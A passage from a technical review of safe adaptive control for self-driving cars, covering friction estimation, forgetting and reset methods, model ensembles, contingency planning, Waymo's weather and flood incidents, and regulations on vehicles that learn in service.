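For the hour's drive, $\ln T$ is 10.5 and $(\ln T)^{46}$ is about $10^{47}$. The car's estimates of $a$ and $b$ would have to be accurate to 47 decimal places. If the error falls as one over the square root of the number of measurements, this accuracy requires about $10^{94}$ measurements, but the car makes only 36,000 in the hour.

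A longer drive makes the condition stricter at first, because the logarithm grows with $T$. The warm-up error of $T^{-1/4}$ eventually falls faster than the required level, but drops below it only when $T$ reaches about $10^{574}$, whereas the universe is about $4 \times 10^{18}$ tenths of a second old. Even the smaller error of $1/\sqrt{T}$, which the algorithm can reach by the end of a run with large pushes, is not small enough until $T$ is about $10^{255}$.

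These figures don't show that the algorithm would perform badly in an hour. The exponent is probably 46 because that was convenient for the proof, since a mathematician interested only in large $T$ has no reason to make it smaller. A sharper analysis might reduce it greatly, and simulations could measure the regret directly. But as it stands, the theorem gives no figure for the regret on any drive a car could make.

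The safety argument depends much less on this condition. It relies on the starting controller during the warm-up and on clipping afterwards. Clipping works at any step where the true $a$ and $b$ lie within the calculated error bounds and at least one command is safe for all values within those bounds. An engineer could check both requirements for a realistic $T$. This would give a probability of staying within the limits of the model, which is not yet a crash rate.

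### How well the model fits a car

Schiffer and Janson present the one-dimensional problem as a foundation and give room temperature as an example of a real system that fits it. A car's speed control resembles this in light traffic on a dry road, but several assumptions fail in rain and wind.

A constant headwind violates the assumption that the pushes average out to zero. Suppose $a = b = 1$, the controller removes 10 per cent of the speed error at each step, and a headwind slows the car by 0.03 m/s per step. The car settles 0.3 m/s below its target, where the correction balances the wind. The estimator has no term for wind, and the same data would fit a car in still air with $a = 1.1$. Its error bounds also assume zero-mean pushes, so they may exclude the true values of $a$ and $b$, in which case the clipping would protect a set of cars that doesn't include the real one.

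This problem looks solvable. A disturbance observer could cancel most of the steady wind's effect, or the algorithm could estimate a constant force as a third parameter. Either change would need its own proof, because the remaining error in the wind estimate also affects the expected state.

**Limited grip.** In the model, doubling a command always doubles its effect, but on a real road, acceleration and braking cannot exceed $\mu g$. At a speed error of 1.2, the car with the wide ranges had to brake at 6.4 m/s², which is possible on dry asphalt but not on a wet road with μ at 0.5. On snow with μ at 0.2, even the 2 m/s² needed with perfect knowledge is just beyond the limit.

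Learning makes this worse. During an hour of gentle driving on snow, the estimate of $b$ settles near 1 and its error bound shrinks. The algorithm then applies the smaller bound to hard braking, which it has never tried.

Schiffer and Janson discuss limits on the commands in both of their papers and expect that small changes to the algorithms would handle them. Li and colleagues already include such limits, as do Hutchinson and colleagues. In all these cases, the designer knows the limits in advance. This is possible for a motor's maximum torque but not for a road's grip, which would have to be treated as a separate unknown parameter.

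The model allows commands of any size, so one command can bring the expected state back within the limits from anywhere. But a real car that is 10 m/s too fast for a wet bend needs at least two seconds of full braking, or 20 steps. Position is harder still to correct, because a command changes the speed before it changes the position. Schiffer and Janson point out that in higher dimensions, when disturbances are unbounded and one step is not enough to return, it isn't clear how to define safety.

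The methods with several state variables can plan over many steps, but they stay close to a desired state. Li and colleagues compare their task to holding a drone near a point in the wind, and suggest using another controller to bring it there first. For a car, the corresponding task is to hold a speed that is already safe. None of the five results covers how to choose that speed from an uncertain forecast of the grip ahead.

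**Constant road conditions.** The true $a$ and $b$ never change during the run. The error bounds can therefore shrink, because early measurements remain as useful as later ones. If the car drives from asphalt onto snow after half an hour, the estimator has 18,000 measurements from the old surface and gains only ten per second from the new one.

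## When the road changes faster than the car can learn

After half an hour on dry asphalt, a car may have a very precise estimate of its grip. If it then drives onto snow, that precision slows the correction. Suppose the car could measure μ directly ten times a second, with some noise, and averaged all its measurements. After half an hour it has 18,000 of them, so a new one gets a weight of about 1/18,000. If μ drops from 0.9 to 0.2, the average takes another half hour to reach 0.55, and six and a half hours to come within 0.05 of the true value.

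The error bound is just as misleading. If each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 18,000 measurements has a standard deviation of about 0.002, so the safety filter keeps approving speeds for dry asphalt.

Least squares has the same weakness. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) notes that the standard version responds less and less to new errors as data accumulate, which makes it unsuitable for parameters that change.

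### Forgetting old data

The usual remedy is to give old measurements less weight. In the version that *A Tutorial on Linear Least Square Estimation* (2022) describes, the estimator minimises

$\dfrac12\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda^{k-j}\,(y_j-\hat y_j)^2$

where $y_j$ is a measurement and $\hat y_j$ is the value that the estimated parameters predict for it. The forgetting factor λ is at most 1, and a smaller value makes old data fade faster. In the averaging example, a new measurement eventually gets a constant weight of $1-\lambda$, however long the car has been driving.

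The table shows what happens to the same car at 20 metres per second. The last column gives the value of μ that the car can assume while still on dry asphalt, with a 1 per cent risk that noise has made this value too high.

| Forgetting factor λ | Time to come within 0.05 of the true μ on snow | Distance covered | Usable μ on dry asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 6.5 hours | 468 km | 0.89 |
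| 0.999 | 4.4 minutes | 5.3 km | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 26 seconds | 530 m | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 seconds | 52 m | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 seconds | 8 m | 0.50 |

With λ at 0.99, the car can use nearly all its grip on asphalt, but it drives half a kilometre onto the snow before the estimate is right. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is right after only 8 metres, but the car has to treat every dry road as wet. Measuring more often would improve the trade-off if the errors in successive measurements were independent.

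These figures are optimistic, because gentle driving provides almost no information about μ. On a long straight, the estimator discounts the data from the last bend but gains almost nothing to replace it. With λ at 0.99, one minute of straight driving cuts the weight of that data to 0.2 per cent. The estimator then becomes so sensitive that noise alone can throw it far off, a problem called windup.

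*Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) describes how to avoid this by forgetting only where new data arrive. On the straight, the car could keep updating its estimate of air resistance without changing its estimate of μ, though the old value of μ may be wrong by the next bend.

### Resetting the estimate when the tyres slip

The car can check for signs that its model has stopped working, instead of forgetting old data at a constant rate. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (Zhou, Chang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its controller, from Purdue University, has a planner, a faster layer that tracks the planned speed, and a monitor for the friction estimate.

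The planner runs 50 times a second and looks about five seconds ahead. It tries to cover as much distance as possible while keeping the car in its lane and within the tyre forces that the current estimate allows.

The tracking layer runs 200 times a second. It calculates the force that the planned speed should require, then adds a correction for the measured speed error. The correction can counter any unmodelled acceleration up to 0.74 m/s², whether from wind or a wrong friction value. To leave room for it, the planner reserves about 1,390 newtons of force at the rear wheels, which do all the driving and braking in this model. At the lowest grip the design allows for, the rear tyres can produce only about 1,590 newtons, so the reserve would take up 87 per cent of that force.

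The monitor measures how steeply tyre force rises with slip in the latest data. A nearly flat slope means that the tyres are close to their peak or past it. The estimator's tyre model covers only tyres that still grip, so learning from such data would distort the estimate. The monitor therefore suspends normal learning and moves the estimate towards the lowest permitted grip:

$\hat\theta \leftarrow \gamma\,\hat\theta + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\max}$

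The parameter θ grows as grip falls, so $\theta_{\max}$ represents the most slippery road in the range. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the estimate moves toward $\theta_{\max}$. If γ is 0.9, the lowest permitted μ is 0.2 and the load on the tyres stays constant, an estimated μ of 1.0 falls to 0.71 after one update and to 0.38 after five.

The estimate falls in steps because, after a sudden drop, the car might already be going too fast for the new limits, leaving the planner with no solution. The monitor also restores the estimator's large initial gain, which removes the overconfidence that made the plain average slow and lets the estimate move quickly once the tyres grip again.

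### One lap over six surfaces

Zhou and colleagues tested the controller in a detailed simulator on a 2.4-kilometre circuit. After 23 metres of dry road with μ at 1.0, the car reached sections where μ was 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. They compared the controller with three others that used the same kind of planner but a fixed μ.

| Controller | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed μ of 1.0 | Crashed after 200 m |
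| Fixed μ of 0.6 | Crashed after 262 m |
| Fixed μ of 0.3 | Finished in 202.7 s |
| Adaptive, starting from 1.0 | Finished in 153.2 s |

The adaptive controller started with the same wrong estimate as the first controller that crashed, but corrected it in time. The estimate fell sharply at both drops in grip and rose more gradually on the better surfaces. The car strayed at most 0.77 metres from the path, well inside the simulation's 4.5-metre lane. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide would have had 8 centimetres to spare.

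Adapting worked better than guessing on this lap, but the lap doesn't show whether this method is better than other estimators, because none of the methods it was compared with adapted. The planner also drove as fast as the estimated grip allowed, so the tyres were often loaded heavily enough to reveal a change in grip. If a car cruised gently onto ice, the monitor would have no flat slope to detect.

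The formal guarantee concerns the speed error $e$, the difference between the actual and the planned speed. With the settings of the simulation, it is

$e(t)^2 \le e(0)^2\,e^{-14.8\,t} + 0.05^2\,\big(1-e^{-14.8\,t}\big)$

where $t$ is in seconds and $e$ in metres per second. If the error starts at no more than 0.05 m/s, it stays there. The bound doesn't require the friction estimate to be right, which is useful just after a change.

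It requires the tyres to deliver the commanded force and the unmodelled acceleration to stay below 0.74 m/s². If the car commands 4 m/s² of braking and the road allows only 2 m/s², both conditions fail. The assumed range of μ also goes no lower than 0.2, so it excludes ice, where μ is 0.1.

The guarantee also doesn't cover collisions or staying in the lane. A car can stay within 0.05 m/s of its planned speed and still leave the road if the planner assumed more grip than the bend offered. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the friction estimate converges to the true value, but only if μ and the load on the tyres stay constant, no reset occurs and the commands keep varying enough.

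### Recognising a surface instead of learning it

A car can respond faster if it already has a model for the new surface and only needs to recognise that surface. In *Ensemble Gaussian Processes for Adaptive Autonomous Driving on Multi-friction Surfaces*, Nagy, Amine and colleagues (2023) trained a separate set of Gaussian processes on each of several surfaces before the drive. On the road, their program predicts the car's motion with a weighted average of these models. It picks the weights that best fit the last 11 measurements, with a penalty for changing the weights abruptly.

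In a simulation with a full-size car, a controller with an ensemble of models for μ at 0.5 and 1.1 completed a lap of a track that also had a section at 0.8. A controller with only the high-friction model failed after 40 metres on the slippery section, and one with only the low-friction model failed after 240 metres, where the grip was better. A low estimate of grip protects a car if it makes the car slow down, as in the Purdue test, but here every controller had to follow the same speed profile.

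The weights responded at once when the surface changed in a bend, but took much longer when it changed on a straight. Nagy and colleagues also acknowledge that a weighted average can't represent a surface outside the range of its models, so one that combines models for friction coefficients of 0.5 and 1.1 can't represent ice.

Another weakness is that their formula for prediction uncertainty combines the models' variances but ignores how far apart their predictions are. If two equally uncertain models have equal weight, the calculated variance is half that of either model. The calculated uncertainty would therefore be lowest when the car couldn't tell which surface it was on. Their controller did not yet use this variance as a safety limit.

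A car can store far more models. In *LLA-MPC* (AL-Sunni, Almubarak and colleagues, 2025), a simulated miniature racing car stored 20,000 and switched to whichever had best predicted the last 0.2 seconds. A shorter window lets the car react faster but makes it more sensitive to noise, as faster forgetting does. After a sudden 40 per cent drop in friction, the car adapted quickly, while a rival with gradual learning ran off the track. If the drop came before the rival had finished its initial training, the rival could not complete the second lap on one of the two circuits.

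Liao, AL-Sunni and Dolan (2026), in *LLA-MPC on Embedded Hardware*, explain that a bank of models can jump straight to a new value, while a single running estimate has to move through all the values in between. Their small physical car completed over six laps across changing surfaces with 5,000 models, but only one with a fixed model. The comparison favoured the bank, because the fixed model came from driving on rubber tyres and the test car had slippery plastic ones. The window was longer than in the simulation, at 60 steps, or at least 1.5 seconds at the stated rate. A car at 20 metres per second would travel 30 metres in 1.5 seconds.

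### Pooling recordings from several surfaces

*Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee, 2026) presents a controller that predicts the car's motion from short recordings of earlier driving instead of a vehicle model. The controller looks for a weighted mixture of recordings that starts with the car's recent motion and continues with the planned commands. The rest of the motion in that mixture is the prediction. The weights add up to one, and the controller penalises both poor matches and large weights. It pools recordings from different surfaces and doesn't require the current surface to be identified.

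Suppose the pool holds two recordings with the same steering command, one from dry road, where the car turned at 20 degrees per second, and one from snow, where it turned at 12. If the real car has just steered this way and turned at 12, only a mixture dominated by the snow recording fits, and the prediction is nearly right. Beerwerth and colleagues call this separation. If the car is driving straight and will continue to do so, recordings from both surfaces fit, but they also predict the same motion, a case called benign mixing.

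Misattribution occurs when the car has been driving straight on snow and is about to turn. Its recent motion fits both surfaces equally well, so the program weights them equally and predicts that the car will turn at 16 degrees per second. It turns at only 12 and runs wide.

The team measured the effect by simulating driving at two friction levels and comparing predictions from three sets of recordings. The table gives the median position error over the next second.

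| Recordings used | Error at μ = 0.5 | Error at μ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same friction (matched) | 12.7 cm | 23.6 cm |
| Both, pooled | 18.8 cm | 24.6 cm |
| Other friction (mismatched) | 42.5 cm | 51.7 cm |

Pooling the data kept the error within 1.5 times the error with matched data, while mismatched data raised it by a factor of 2.2 to 3.4. But most of the increase from pooling occurred on the slippery surface, where errors are more dangerous. High-grip recordings could reproduce the motion of a car on a slippery road fairly well, but it was much harder to reproduce high-grip motion from slippery-road recordings.

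The team also calculated the friction implied by the pooled predictions on a simulated track. In the parts of the slippery zone where friction mattered most, this was 0.77, but the true value was 0.5. A car that planned its braking using 0.77 would expect to stop from 80 km/h in 33 metres but would need 50.

The largest prediction errors came at the start of manoeuvres and where the friction changed. The controller on this track matched the last half second of driving, so just after a change, that half second still included motion on the old surface. Over a whole lap, the car followed its path about as closely as it did with a conventional model predictive controller, with median errors of 13.7 and 13.3 centimetres respectively.

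A controller can track closely even with a poor model, however. In the slippery zone, the controller with mismatched data had the worst predictions but the smallest tracking error, because its overestimate of the grip happened to offset a tendency to cut corners. The method also depends on what the recordings cover. The pooled controller failed on a new track where 68 per cent of the planned speeds were higher than any in the data.

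The physical tests used one-eighteenth-scale cars, with rubber tyres for high friction and a smooth film over the tyres for low friction. Tracking errors with pooled and matched data differed by at most 0.2 centimetres. Mismatched data raised the error on the slippery tyres from 1.5 to 3.0 centimetres but reduced it on the rubber tyres, partly because the car drove about 5 per cent more slowly. Each car kept the same tyres throughout a run, so the tests support pooling on a constant surface but did not cover changes in friction during a drive.

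### The first second on ice

None of these methods protects the car before the new surface has affected its motion. In the simulation by Vaskov and colleagues, the estimate began to adjust only when the car swerved, and then took about a second to settle.

A second can be too long even for a car with grip in reserve. Suppose the car takes a wet bend of radius 100 metres at 62 km/h, using 60 per cent of the available grip, and then meets ice with μ = 0.1. The bend requires a sideways acceleration of 2.9 m/s², but the ice allows only 1.0 m/s². Within a second the car slides about a metre towards the outside, which is more than the 0.85 metres it had to spare.

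On a snow patch with μ at 0.2, the same car would slide only half a metre in that second, though it would still be moving outwards. Reserve grip gives the car more time to respond to a moderate change, but to take the bend on ice without sliding, it would have to enter at 36 km/h.

Slowing down in advance works if the car gets a warning, for example from a camera or a friction map. Braking from 62 to 36 km/h at 3 m/s² takes 33 metres, or 41 if the car takes half a second to respond. The warning has to come at least that far before the ice.

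Even without a definite warning, the car can prepare for a surface it considers possible. *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles* reports a test at Stanford University with an automated Volkswagen GTI on a snow-covered left turn. At 5 metres per second, the car can make a turn with a radius of 10 metres on snow (μ = 0.25), but it needs a radius of 25 metres on ice (μ = 0.1). The contingency planner therefore made the car swing wide and steer early for a gentler turn, although it had detected no ice.

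When the team repeated the turn on polished ice, the car with an ordinary planner followed the middle of the lane, slid off the road and recovered only on the snow beyond. Once it was on the ice, no manoeuvre could have kept it on the road. With the contingency planner, the car went 20 centimetres over the edge. That planner controlled only the steering, and the team conceded that slowing down might have been the simplest solution.

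*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2021) argues that contingency planning changes normal driving less than other ways of guarding against uncertainty. This advantage is small when grip could fall sharply. A car that must hold its line if the surface turns to ice can use half the available grip on snow, but only a ninth on dry asphalt. Assuming the worst surface everywhere would mean taking every bend with a 100-metre radius at 36 km/h, so a designer has to decide where ice is plausible, such as on a bridge on a cold morning.

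## How robotaxi fleets and vehicle rules treat learning and bad weather today

Companies that run driverless taxis have to judge where ice or deep water is plausible across whole cities, because nobody on board can assess the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is the leading robotaxi operator in the United States and had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. Waymo says its driving software learns away from the road. The company takes its cars off the streets in the worst weather.

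### How a fleet learns

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learning loops. In the inner loop, the driving policy practises in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties for its actions. The outer loop starts with real journeys:

1. A program called the Critic searches the fleet's recorded driving for poor behaviour.
2. Waymo generates better ways of handling those situations and trains the policy on them.
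3. The company tests the new policy in the simulator, where the Critic checks that the fault has gone.
4. Waymo sends the new software to the cars only after its safety process has found no unreasonable risk.

This is offline learning on a very large scale. Every car runs a version that engineers have already tested, and one car's mistake can lead to improvements in all the others. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, for example, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but they sometimes asked staff for confirmation first. The requests piled up, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company responded by updating the whole fleet with information about power cuts.

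The disadvantage of correcting software through releases is delay. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. According to the recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026), corrected software began to reach the cars 29 days later, on 16 June, and every driverless car had it after 42 days, on 29 June. Grip can change within a second, so releases can't replace an estimate of the grip under the car.

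In its public descriptions, Waymo does not mention any training inside the car. The car runs a compressed "student" copy of a larger "teacher" model that is too big for the vehicle's computer. Retraining the student in the car would be awkward, if only because the teacher is not on board.

Waymo's cars carry a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against traffic laws and physics-based limits, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The layer acts as a safety filter, but Waymo does not say what friction coefficient μ the limits assume. If they assumed dry asphalt, the layer would approve braking at 7 m/s² on a wet road that allows only 4.9 m/s². Waymo also calls the layer AI-based, so it may be much harder to verify than the simple fallback controller in a Simplex design.

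Waymo's approach seems typical. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, write that developers often treat a driving policy as fixed after training and change it only by retraining offline. They propose a method called SAGE that would let a car keep learning after its release. Several neural networks predict what will happen over the next few steps, and the program calculates a danger score:

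$F = \beta\,\hat c + (1-\beta)\,\hat\sigma$

Here $\hat c$ is the predicted probability of a safety violation, $\hat\sigma$ is that prediction's uncertainty, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. When $F$ exceeds a threshold, a human or a backup program takes over, and the policy later trains on what that expert did. The threshold drops when recent predictions have been wrong, so the car hands over control sooner in unfamiliar conditions.

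Like other methods that rely on prediction errors, SAGE could react too late when a car drives gently onto ice. Its uncertainty term also averages the spread that each network predicts but leaves out disagreement between the networks, a weakness it shares with the ensemble of Nagy and colleagues. Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulations and on recorded driving scenarios. They also tested SAGE on a mobile robot, but not in a car on a public road.

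### What Waymo says about slippery roads

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) describes the company's preparations for winter. Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surfaces, and adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. The car relies on what it "sees (and feels)" and on the behaviour of other road users, and it shares the conditions it finds with the rest of the fleet in that city.

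Waymo does not explain how a car measures traction, whether it calculates μ, or how much it slows down. It gives no error rate for recognising ice and does not say how long a report from another car stays valid. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell how large a safety margin the cars keep.

It is also unclear whether anything in the car learns while it drives. Updating an estimate of grip from wheel slip would be parameter learning, but recognising ice and looking up a stored speed would not be learning. Waymo calls the cars' responses consistent and thoroughly tested, which fits either design but hardly fits a policy that retrains itself on the road.

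The company trained and tested the system by driving in snowy parts of New York State, Michigan and the Sierra Nevada, practising traction loss on ice at closed test sites, and simulating rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. By October 2025 it had collected tens of thousands of miles in snow, equivalent to less than a thousandth of the more than 100 million miles its fleet had driven without a driver. Test sites partly make up for the limited snow driving, since engineers can repeat a skid there as often as they like.

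The following winter produced little public evidence about grip. In January 2026, forecasters expected up to an inch of ice in Atlanta, where Waymo was already carrying passengers without drivers. Neither Waymo nor its competitor May Mobility, whose vans had a standby operator on board, said it planned to drive through the ice. Waymo said it would adjust its operations, and May Mobility said it would suspend service if necessary, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026).

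In March, Waymo released footage of its cars on slushy streets in six places, including New York, Denver and Detroit. Hunt (2026) notes that the street in the Philadelphia section had just been ploughed and that Waymo had no driverless service there. Waymo told her about changes related to battery charging, differences in how cities clear their roads, and pick-up points blocked by snowbanks, but none related to braking or cornering.

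Waymo opened its service in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing in snow two months later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Detroit may be a harder test. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had joined Waymo's there by November. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo adds radar and laser sensors. Comparing them could show how well each approach detects snow and ice, but none of these sensors measures the force a tyre can produce.

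### Flooded streets are a different problem

Deep water can make a car uncontrollable even on a road with excellent grip, because the water lifts the car and reduces the load on its tyres. A 2,200-kilogram car with a watertight floor of 8 square metres loses half that load, and with it half its maximum braking force, once still water stands 14 centimetres above the bottom of the floor. At 28 centimetres the car floats. To avoid this, the car needs an estimate of the water depth ahead rather than of μ.

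On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a 40 mph (64 km/h) road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, their software might slow down for water that could be too deep to cross but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that in the flood, the car detected such water, slowed down and carried on. Better perception or a better friction estimate would not have corrected that decision.

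On the day of the accident, Waymo shrank its cars' operating domain as a first remedy. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This remedy also left the cars' driving behaviour unchanged. The company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

This kind of restriction depends on a timely warning. In Atlanta on 20 May, an empty Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any alert and before Waymo's own triggers had taken effect, according to the company's explanation in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

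A journalist was riding in another car that afternoon and got stuck three times. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes the journey:

- The car pulled over into a flooded car park, and a Waymo employee had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later, it entered a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and then drove out by itself.
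- Under a bridge, it chose the lane with deeper water, although cars in the other lane were getting through more easily.

If the passenger's account of the speed is right, the second case, unlike the San Antonio accident, looks like a failure of perception. The third suggests that the car could not compare depths. Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, says in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that self-driving cars typically struggle to estimate a puddle's depth, and that water can scatter the light from their laser sensors. Only Waymo's logs could confirm what the cars detected. None of the published accounts describes a car that recognised the surface correctly and then misjudged its tyres' grip.

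Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities that month. It had paused service in San Francisco during a flash-flood warning in December 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

The next big storm reached San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo had tracked it for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but did not pause service until after 11 a.m. By then, according to the mayor, at least five cars were stranded in flooded streets. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) describes a passenger whose car sat in a flooded junction for half an hour before staff moved it remotely. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that videos showed other cars blocking traffic, one in the middle of a flooded crossing.

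Stopping was probably safer for these cars than driving on into deeper water, but a standstill is not always safe. A car that stops in a flooded junction may be in rising water and may block an ambulance. It needs to turn away earlier, while a dry street is still available.

Waymo paused the service for the next storm at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the rain arrived. In ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the company attributes the pause to the storm forecast, unusually high tides and official public safety advice. That advice also mentioned strong coastal winds, but Waymo did not list wind separately. Such a pause protects passengers without requiring the car to learn anything. While it lasts, the fleet collects no driverless data in the conditions it handles worst, so the company has to get data on those conditions from test drives, closed sites and simulation.

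### Driverless trucks in wind and rain

Operators of driverless trucks also restrict the weather they drive in, and wind matters more for trucks than for cars. Aurora Innovation began carrying freight without drivers between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. It started in daylight and good weather and planned to add night driving first, then rain and strong wind. The company had to validate its software for the new conditions before each extension, so trucks did not gradually extend their own limits on the road.

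Crosswinds affect a truck more when it carries less load. A crosswind of 20 metres per second pushes on a truck and trailer with a side-force area of 45 square metres with about 10,800 newtons. To resist this, the tyres must supply 0.3 m/s² of sideways acceleration when the total mass is 36 tonnes, and 0.7 m/s² when it is 15 tonnes after unloading. An operator can therefore set one cautious wind limit for every journey, or weigh each load and allow more wind for heavier loads.

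### A regulator asks for proof that a correction works

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of problems in construction zones. Although weather was not the reason, the case shows how a regulator may respond when retraining has not removed a fault.

After the incidents in April and May, Waymo stopped freeway trips, changed its software and began to resume the trips on 25 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and slow down near them. Waymo cars were still involved in eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

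California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the restriction will stay in force until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in other states and later recalled 4,488 vehicles, with a freeway driving ban as the interim remedy.

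Showing that a correction has worked takes a lot of driving. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four or five days. Even if the next correction worked perfectly, the fleet would have to drive for about four weeks without an incident, at its earlier daily freeway mileage, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had at least halved. Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, but a test fleet that covers a tenth of that daily distance would need ten times as long.

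The same calculation comes out much worse for a car that learns on its own. The thousands of cars here ran known software releases, so engineers could combine their records. If each car had its own policy that kept changing, an incident-free month in one car would be weak evidence about another car, or even about the same car a month later.

### What the rules say about software that changes

Most vehicle rules regulate each software release on the assumption that the software won't change until the next one. Few of them mention a car that changes its own driving between releases.

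UN Regulation 156, which the EU and Japan apply to software updates, defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. Before releasing one, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any function that the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval. The regulation doesn't address learning inside the car, because no package is delivered. A running estimate of the friction coefficient μ probably raises no difficulty, because the approved program calculates it just as it calculates speed. A policy that retrains itself does raise a difficulty, because the car's behaviour would change while the approved version number stayed the same.

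UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses the same system for software changes. The regulation requires the car to adapt its speed to conditions such as bad weather but lets the manufacturer choose the method. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, still a draft at the start of 2026, relies on audits of the manufacturer, a safety case (a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe) and monitoring in service. These rules could in principle allow a car that learns, if the safety case covers what it may learn.

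The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Under the regulation as adopted in 2022, the manufacturer must define the operating domain, and the vehicle must respond safely when it reaches the edge of that domain. Approval applies to a vehicle type, and the manufacturer must report changes to the approved design. A change that takes the car beyond the approved description needs a new decision by the authority, so in practice a car can learn in service, at most, within that description.

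The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider specified and had assessed in advance do not count as a substantial modification, so they need no new assessment. In the wet-bend example, a manufacturer could specify that the car's estimate of μ may vary between 0.1 and 1.0 and test the controller across that range, but it could hardly list everything that a neural network might learn. However, most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to vehicles that need EU type approval. Lawmakers are to take them into account when they write future vehicle rules, so for now the provision is a possible model for car rules but does not itself authorize learning in cars.

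In the United States, companies do not need federal approval before putting an automated car on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA can act when it finds a defect. In the flood recall, for example, NHTSA's formal role began after a car had entered the water. The rules do not address learning in service, and the manufacturer is responsible for the result.

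California requires a permit. Manufacturers must identify the conditions in which their cars cannot drive reliably, such as snow, fog, black ice and wet roads, and they need approval before extending the operating domain. A car that learned to drive faster on wet roads it was already allowed to use might not need a new permit, but it would need one if it learned to handle ice and began driving in conditions the permit excluded.

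Three technical standards come closer to the engineering questions, though they have the force of law only where a regulator or contract adopts them.

- **ISO 21448** deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as a camera that mistakes ice for wet asphalt. It asks manufacturers to monitor vehicles after release and to reassess the risk when they find new hazards. It doesn't forbid learning in service, but each change in behaviour would call for such a reassessment.
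- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components over their whole life, from the choice of training data to monitoring on the road. It is written mainly with trained and released models in mind. Learning in service is conditional in the same sense, because a changed model needs fresh evidence.
- **UL 4600** requires a safety case and does not prescribe a technology. Koopman, whose objections to the following-distance formula came up earlier, led the drafting. A learning car is acceptable if the safety case remains valid as the car changes, so the manufacturer would have to argue in advance for every version that the car could turn itself into.

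## What would have to be shown before such learning is deployed

A mathematical guarantee can be part of the safety case for a car that keeps learning in service. Its value depends on which events it rules out, for how long and under which assumptions.

### What a guarantee covers

Most of the proofs in the earlier sections show that the car will not violate a limit, such as the edge of the lane or a minimum gap. Passengers care more about collisions, but a guarantee against them requires assumptions about other drivers. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for instance, guarantees only that the car itself will not cause a crash.

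A weaker guarantee would allow some crashes but limit their severity. In the earlier example with 50 metres of free road and μ as low as 0.1, the worst-case speed limit was 36 km/h. If the designer accepts impacts at up to 20 km/h, the limit rises only to 41 km/h.

The period the guarantee covers matters even more. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each makes 20 trips a day for five years. Each trip is 10 miles (16 kilometres) long and takes 24 minutes, and the car issues ten commands a second. The table shows how many violations a 99 per cent guarantee allows.

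| No violation, with 99 per cent probability, during | Violations allowed on average |
|---|---|
| Each step | 144 per trip |
| Each trip | 1 in 100 trips |
| The whole life of the fleet | 1 in 3.6 billion trips |

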